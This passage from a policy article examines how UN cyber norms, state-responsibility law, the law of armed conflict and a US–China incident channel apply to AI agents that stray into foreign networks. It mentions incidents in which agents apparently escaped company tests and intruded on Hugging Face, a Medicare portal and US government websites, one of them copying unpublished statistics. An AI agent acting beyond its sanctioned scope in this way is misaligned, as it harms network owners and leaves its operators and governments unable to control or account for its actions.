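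Technical evidence would help less than usual. As with ARTEX, finding widely available tools in a network would not distinguish a spy from a company's runaway test. Even the victim's own tools can confuse investigators. Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for its defence because an American one had too many restrictions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Sometimes investigators can't identify the operator at all. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reported that Transluce found further activity on American federal and state websites that it could not clearly tie to OpenAI.

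The target is a better clue, because a spy would seldom break into an AI company only to read datasets about a hacking test. But the Medicare agent took unpublished government statistics, which an intelligence service might also want.

Asking the other government may not settle the question either. If Canberra had discovered the Medicare intrusion on 20 June and asked Washington about it, American officials could have honestly denied it, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it. They would still have known nothing a week later. A government that receives a sincere denial and then finds proof that the intruder did come from that country will trust the next denial less. States could also exploit the confusion by presenting a real operation as a company's accident.

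### What the UN norms cover

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by them.

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that violates its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages" infrastructure serving the public or impairs its operation. An agent that shut down a water company on its government's orders would clearly breach the norm. But spying on the company, or keeping access to its systems for later use, falls outside the norm as long as it causes no damage or disruption. An agent that stopped the pumps by mistake might also fall outside it, because nobody intended the damage. The norm therefore does little about the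 dangers that AI agents add.

Under another norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share information about remedies. The norm sets no deadline, does not specify who should receive the reports, and does not forbid states to keep flaws for their own use. The United States can cite its disclosure process as compliance and China its 48-hour rule, though the two have very different effects.

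Two more norms are relevant to stray agents. The first is that states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution, which in effect advises against hasty retaliation. The second is that states should respond to reasonable requests to stop malicious activity coming from their territory. The second would have helped Australia only if it had noticed the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might never have noticed without OpenAI's email.

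### When a state answers for what software does

Unlike the voluntary norms, the law of state responsibility is binding. The standard statement of this law is a set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A state is responsible for what its agencies do, even when officials exceed their orders. Responsibility for an AI agent's actions depends largely on who operates it. Because software is a tool, a government could hardly escape responsibility by arguing that its AI agent chose the target.

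| Who runs the agent | Is the state responsible for the intrusion? |
|---|---|
| Its army or intelligence service | Yes, even if the operators or the agent went beyond the orders |
| A company acting on its instructions or under its control | Generally yes, though states and courts disagree about how close the control must be |
| A company acting for itself | No, unless the state later adopts the act as its own, but it may have failed in a duty to prevent harm |

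On the public facts, OpenAI's agents belong in the last row. The duty to prevent harm is called due diligence. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan consider a duty of this kind binding in cyberspace. The United States, Britain and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to establish one.

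Even under the stricter view, the United States probably did not breach the duty in June, because it could not stop an intrusion that nobody knew about. That defense weakens each time an American company reports another stray agent. A government that knows agents sometimes escape its companies' tests, and still requires no precautions, is easier to blame for the next case.

States also disagree about whether entering a foreign network breaks international law by itself. Britain holds that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids it, so an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention. France and the African Union hold that unauthorised access alone can violate sovereignty. If an agent run by a foreign government had entered the Medicare portal and copied statistics, the intrusion would probably have been lawful under the British view and unlawful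 under the African Union's.

The difference affects escalation because a state that has suffered an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be illegal. It may take them only against the state responsible. If Country B disables servers in Country A because of a private company's accident, Country B may itself have broken the law, and Country A may feel entitled to respond. Lawyers have written little about how careful a state must be when it lets software decide who is responsible.

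### Distinction and proportionality

In wartime, the law of armed conflict adds stricter rules for attacks. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only military targets and must use weapons that can be aimed at those targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Commanders must also take precautions and call off an attack if it turns out to break these rules.

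Suppose a commander wants an agent to disable an enemy army's supply database, which runs in a data centre that also serves clinics. Lawyers can estimate the effect on the clinics if an engineer has mapped the route in advance, but not if the agent is free to find its own, because any machine it passes through might stop working. The commander would need to restrict the agent to named systems, set a time limit and make sure it stops at anything unfamiliar. A program that spreads by itself and damages whatever it reaches, as NotPetya did, would be very hard to reconcile with either rule.

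The rules protect less than this example suggests, because governments dispute what counts as an "attack". Some include only operations that cause physical damage or injury, while others also include those that stop a system from working. Espionage is usually not an attack under either definition. Governments also disagree on whether civilian data is protected in the same way as a civilian building. Some, notably China's, have been reluctant to specify how the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace, arguing that this could legitimise fighting there.

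### The UN's permanent cyber mechanism

States discussed these rules in temporary UN groups for two decades. In 2025 they agreed to replace those groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and OpenAI made its admission about Hugging Face on the second day.

Delegates described AI as a "force multiplier" that automates the search for flaws and makes attacks easier for groups with few resources, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, an AI-assisted summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A working group led by Australia and Egypt will look at new technologies and critical infrastructure, so it could take up AI agents that go astray. However, some delegations asked the body not to duplicate other UN talks on AI governance.

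The main dispute, which predates AI, is over whether the rules should be legally binding. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) reported that Russia wants binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, want them to remain voluntary. Russia also wants to discuss the "militarisation of the private sector", by which it means large technology companies that supply armies and intelligence services while presenting themselves as neutral. Moscow has an obvious interest in embarrassing American companies. But a developer that works closely with the Pentagon would find it harder to convince a rival state that its runaway agent was an accident.

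Governments have kept many of the people who could explain such incidents out of the UN's work on cyber rules. In *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) count 92 organisations that applied to take part and 50 that governments blocked. A single government's objection is enough to block an applicant, and Russia alone objected to 43. Kommersant reports that European states also rejected some Russian applicants.

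In October the argument moved to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, France and Ukraine criticised a Russian draft resolution that favoured a binding treaty, and the American delegation called the UN the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Supporters of international rules plan to meet in Nairobi in April 2027 for a summit on responsible military AI.

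The declarations on military AI agreed so far are not binding and contain little about hacking. The American-led political declaration of 2023, which dozens of states have endorsed, defines military AI broadly enough to include a cyber agent but has no separate rule for cyber operations. China and Russia have not endorsed it. A state could also decide that the declaration doesn't cover its cyber agents, much as the Pentagon excluded such systems from its directive on autonomous weapons.

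### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, US officials announced plans for an incident line, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

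DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written after an earlier summit, described Chinese fears that American companies would build powerful hacking systems, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. These fears gave China an incentive to support rules on cyber escalation and communication in a crisis.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China were still setting up the channel (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Each country would use it to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

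That agreement is weak evidence of a shared rule. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then "major" military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first wording would cover an agent that disables a foreign server, but the second might exclude almost all cyber activity. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

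United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the United States and China had confirmed another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. In early December it was unclear what that round had produced or whether the channel was working.

A working channel would be most useful after an accident like the Medicare intrusion, because an early warning from the agent's country of origin could keep the other country from mistaking the accident for a deliberate act. But the company has to report the accident first. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that neither the American nor the Chinese government gets the information it needs from its developers (Lee and Hedlin, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*). No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. A White House task force is working on ways to report them, but it is not a regulator.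 The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but divides oversight among several agencies.

A government may also prefer to stay silent if the stray agent belonged to its intelligence service, because a warning would reveal a secret operation and probably end it. The other side might also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An incident channel is likely to work better for companies' accidents than for military or intelligence operations, where a misunderstanding would be more dangerous.
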